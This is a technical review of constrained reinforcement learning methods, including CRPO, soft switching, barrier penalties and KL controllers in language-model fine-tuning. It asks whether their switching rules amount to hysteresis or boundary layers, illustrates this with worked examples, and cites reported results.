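In the experiments, a cart had to balance a pole and a two-link arm had to swing its tip up, each under two cost limits. CRPO kept costs close to the limits, while a method with learned multipliers kept them too low or too high and earned less reward. However, the plotted curves are averages over ten training runs, and Moskovitz and colleagues showed with a walking robot that averaging can hide swings within each run.

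CRPO's rule comes from optimisation theory, not from switching control. Upadhyay and colleagues credit the underlying method to the Soviet mathematician Naum Shor, and Xu and colleagues name a 2016 algorithm for convex problems as their inspiration. Neither convergence argument uses hysteresis or dwell time.

### Why a tolerance is not hysteresis

The tolerance η only moves a single threshold, although it can look like a hysteresis gap. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.5, each reward step raises the cost by 0.4 and each cost step lowers it by 0.4. The table compares CRPO with a hypothetical hysteresis rule that starts taking cost steps when the cost rises above 25.5 and continues until it falls below 24.5.

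| Update | CRPO: cost | CRPO: step | Hysteresis: cost | Hysteresis: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | Reward | 25.2 | Reward |
| 2 | 25.6 | Cost | 25.6 | Cost |
| 3 | 25.2 | Reward | 25.2 | Cost |
| 4 | 25.6 | Cost | 24.8 | Cost |
| 5 | 25.2 | Reward | 24.4 | Reward |
| 6 | 25.6 | Cost | 24.8 | Reward |
| 7 | 25.2 | Reward | 25.2 | Reward |
| 8 | 25.6 | Cost | 25.6 | Cost |

At a cost of 25.2, CRPO always takes a reward step, while the hysteresis rule takes either a reward step or a cost-reducing step, depending on which threshold the cost crossed last. CRPO's choice depends only on the current cost, so it can switch at every update, and the theorems that limit switching under hysteresis don't apply to it.

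Hysteresis wouldn't obviously improve training. In this example, it reduces switching to a third but makes the cost swing over a range three times as wide. That can be a good trade for a motor, but switching between two gradients has almost no downside.

A brief literature search found no training rule with one threshold for switching and another for switching back, and none that deliberately imposes a minimum number of updates per phase. *Towards Exploiting Geometry and Time for Fast Off-Distribution Adaptation* (2021) uses hysteresis, but at run time. A robot keeps its current base policy until another policy's weight exceeds the current one's by a set margin.

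The closest thing to a dwell time comes from federated learning, which trains one model across many devices, called clients, without collecting their data. In *FEDSGM* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2026), a server averages the clients' constraint values once per round to decide which gradient to use. Each client then takes E steps with that gradient before the next decision. This is meant to save communication, but it also makes each phase last at least E steps.

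When all clients take part and their messages aren't compressed, the error bound after T rounds is proportional to √(E/T), so for a fixed total number of steps it is proportional to E. In a test on breast cancer data, the model had to classify one group of cases as well as possible while keeping its loss on the other below a limit. More local steps per round (a larger E) sped up progress on the objective but increased the oscillation around the limit. A longer dwell time has the same effect on the rail robot. However, more local steps also let the clients' models drift apart, and the test doesn't separate the effect of this drift from that of a longer dwell time.

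The choice of measurement can also bias a switch. The switching rule in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) depends on the worst violation among the clients. If only some clients report, the worst reported violation may be smaller than the worst overall, so the algorithm can keep improving the objective while an absent client is over its limit.

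### Blending the two gradients

Soft switching mixes the reward and cost gradients instead of jumping between them. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) puts a band around the cost limit. When cost is above the band, the algorithm only lowers cost, and when cost is below the band, it only raises reward. Inside the band, it removes from each update direction the part that works against the other, then averages the two.

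For example, suppose the direction that raises reward fastest is (1, 1) and the one that lowers cost fastest is (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0.5), which raises reward but leaves cost unchanged. Removing the part of each direction that opposes the other gives (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), which average to (−0.25, 0.75). A small step in that direction raises reward and lowers cost.

The band has two thresholds, but the update depends only on the current cost, so this is not hysteresis either. Gu and colleagues' convergence result excludes the case where the two directions are exactly opposite, which is the normal situation at the best policy on a limit. In that case, removing the conflict leaves no update, and the policy can stop anywhere inside the band. Their test is consistent with this problem. The cost settled at the boundary of a fixed band that extended 20 above and below the limit, but it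 reached the limit when they gradually shrank the band.

Upadhyay and colleagues' 2025 version gives the cost gradient a weight σ and the reward gradient a weight 1 − σ, where

σ = 1 + β·(J_C − d − η),

with values below 0 counting as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This is a boundary layer of width 1/β in the space of policies. With d = 25, η = 0.5 and β = 4, the blend starts at a cost of 25.25 and becomes a pure cost step at 25.5. If λ* is 3, the two gradients balance at σ = 0.75, so the policy can rest at a cost of about 25.44 where CRPO would keep alternating.

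In theory, soft switching is no faster than hard switching. For convex problems, both need a number of updates proportional to 1/η² to get within η of the solution, but the error bound for hard switching is half as large after the same number of updates. Both bounds apply to an average of many iterates, not the last one.

Soft switching did better in the experiments, which measured the last iterate. Upadhyay and colleagues generated a random convex problem with ten variables and fitted a curve proportional to t^(−α) to the error after t updates, so a larger α means faster convergence. They also tested proximal versions, which evaluate the gradient at the point where the step ends, much as implicit sliding-mode controllers do.

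| Method | α for the objective | α for the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Hard switching | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft switching | 4.5 | 10 |
| Hard switching, proximal | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Soft switching, proximal | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The hard versions needed smaller steps to avoid large oscillations, which partly explains the difference. But the theorems don't cover the soft versions as tested, because they require β = 2/η, which would be 2,000 for a tolerance of 0.001. The experiments used β = 1. The problem also had no noise and involved no reinforcement learning.

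Upadhyay and colleagues trace the oscillation to a rotation in the updates near the limit, similar to the cycling between a policy and its multiplier. They show that the rotation grows with β, and larger values of β did produce larger swings. However, the rotation disappears when the two gradients lie along the same line, as they do at the solution. Swings that persist there are more likely caused by a ramp too steep for the step size, as with the rail robot. A smaller step or a wider ramp would then be enough to stop them.

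The 2026 federated paper adds a reinforcement learning test in which ten clients, with cost limits from 25 to 35, trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart. Across five training runs, learning was steadier and faster with soft switching than with hard switching, but soft switching didn't always produce a safe policy. When it was used in training on a single machine, the average cost ended at 33.2 against a limit of 30, while the federated version without compression ended at 27.6 with almost the same reward.

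### Penalties that begin before the limit

A gradual penalty is another way to soften the change at the limit. In *P2BPO*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024) use a "permeable" barrier, in which part of the penalty applies before the policy breaks the limit. If x is the excess cost, suitably scaled, the penalty is

(1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βx)).

A large β makes this almost zero below the limit and almost equal to x above it. The slope of the penalty shows how strongly training pushes against further cost:

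| Excess cost x | Slope, β = 1 | Slope, β = 10 | Slope, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The method also has a penalty factor χ, which rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. This is the same integral control that an ordinary Lagrange multiplier provides, so the ramp supplements the multiplier instead of replacing it.

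That may explain what happened when Dey and colleagues varied β on a running humanoid. With β = 100, the cost fluctuated rapidly around the limit, as expected with a steep ramp. With β = 1, it rose and fell in slow waves like those of a learned multiplier. At that setting the slope hardly changes across the limit, which probably leaves most of the correction to χ. β = 10 gave the steadiest cost and more reward.

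The main comparison tested the permeable barrier against eight other methods on eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds. On seven tasks, the barrier earned the most reward of any method that met the limit, though some margins were narrow. When driving a car in a circle, for example, it earned 1,275 at a cost of 25, while an ordinary multiplier earned 1,223 at a cost of 22. On the remaining task, where a point robot had to reach goals, the barrier's average cost of 27 exceeded the limit.

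Dey and colleagues also give a bound of m·ln 2/β, for m limits, on the difference between the best values of the penalised and constrained problems, but the derivation shows only that the ramp can worsen the best value by at most this amount. It doesn't bound the violation. If χ stayed at 1, the slope could never exceed 1, and a policy that gained two units of reward for each unit of cost would exceed the limit despite the penalty.

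*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier that gets steeper as the policy approaches the limit. At a distance s below the limit, the slope is 1/(τs), where τ is a setting. Once s falls to 1/τ², the slope stays at τ, including beyond the limit. With τ = 10, the slope is 0.1 at a distance of 1, 1 at a distance of 0.1, and 10 at a distance of 0.01 or closer.

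The policy settles where the slope equals λ*, which is 1/(τλ*) below the limit. If λ* is 1, the distance is 0.1 and the policy loses about 0.1 in reward. Doubling τ halves the distance but makes the slope change twice as fast at the resting point, which is the same trade-off as for a boundary layer. A general theorem in the paper limits the loss to m/τ plus a term for an extra reward that encourages exploration near the limit.

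The method did well on four simulated robots with speed limits, each trained with six random seeds. The table compares it with IPO, which uses an older logarithmic barrier, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

| Robot (cost limit) | Preemptive penalty: return, cost | IPO: return, cost | Multiplier: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342, 239 | 1,096, 247 | 1,307, 259 |
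| Walker (333) | 3,572, 313 | 3,138, 344 | 2,785, 295 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752, 449 | 3,966, 505 | 3,444, 467 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747, 432 | 3,835, 476 | 3,303, 515 |

The preemptive penalty met every limit on average. Its costs also varied much less between training runs, with a 95 per cent interval of ±16 on HalfCheetah compared with ±294 for the multiplier. This shows consistency across runs but doesn't measure oscillation within a run. The comparison leaves out PID control. Starting a penalty early is not enough by itself, since IPO also does this and exceeded three of the four limits here and seven of the eight in Dey and colleagues' experiments.

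One theoretical claim in the paper is too strong, namely that from any initial policy, the method's total violation is lower than an ordinary multiplier's by a positive amount that grows without bound. If the limit is so loose that neither method ever breaks it, both totals are zero and there is no gap.

Yang and colleagues also write that the control of Lagrange multipliers "exhibits hysteresis", by which they mean the multiplier's lag rather than a pair of switching thresholds. Their own penalty has no memory. Like the permeable barrier, it resembles a boundary layer but doesn't use a theorem from switching control.

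### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, using a reward that reflects people's preferences. To stop the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a controller that adjusts the weight w of this penalty to keep the divergence near a target:

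e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2,
w ← w·(1 + 0.1·e).

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so w rises by 2 per cent. Even under a persistent large error, w takes about 35 updates to double.

The clipped correction sets the rate at which w changes, so this is integral control on a logarithmic scale, with the same lag as a learned multiplier. The clipping resembles a boundary layer because the correction is proportional to small errors and constant for large ones, but the controller is based on classical feedback control, not switching control. The clip prevents sudden jumps in w but sets no minimum time between reversals.

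Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains language models with a learned multiplier. One model scores helpfulness and another scores harm, and the multiplier rises while average harm is above its limit. Constrained RLHF, also from 2023, uses multipliers to stop training from pushing a reward score past the point where higher scores no longer mean better answers. These multipliers can overshoot for the same reason as those in robot training. How much they overshoot depends on the learning rates and how quickly the model responds.

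*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that badly tuned multipliers can cause oscillation or make updates too conservative when training a model to reason more briefly. It instead applies CRPO's rule directly. Training shortens the model's reasoning while accuracy is high enough, and restores accuracy when the model does worse than a reference model. The paper describes this procedure as stable in practice.

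The rule still has only one threshold, and noise can trigger it. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent and each check uses 256 independent questions. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so noise often determines the next step when the model is close to the reference. This may do little harm, because on average the noise turns a hard switch into a soft one. The closer the model is to the threshold, the more evenly noise divides the updates between the two goals.

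DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a ramp to limit the length of answers. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) receive no length penalty. The penalty then grows linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens receives a penalty of 0.5. Each extra token on the ramp adds about 0.0002 to the penalty, whereas a single extra token could add the full 1 at a hard cut-off.

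This ramp also looks like a boundary layer, but its designers meant it to reduce noise in the reward. A hard cut-off adds noise because it can punish sound reasoning merely for being slightly too long. The cut-off doesn't necessarily create a switching surface in training, because the model's answers vary in length. A small change to the policy only slightly changes the share of answers beyond the cut-off, so the average penalty varies smoothly even without a ramp. The ramp gives the model a more informative reward for each answer, but that isn't evidence that it prevents oscillation.
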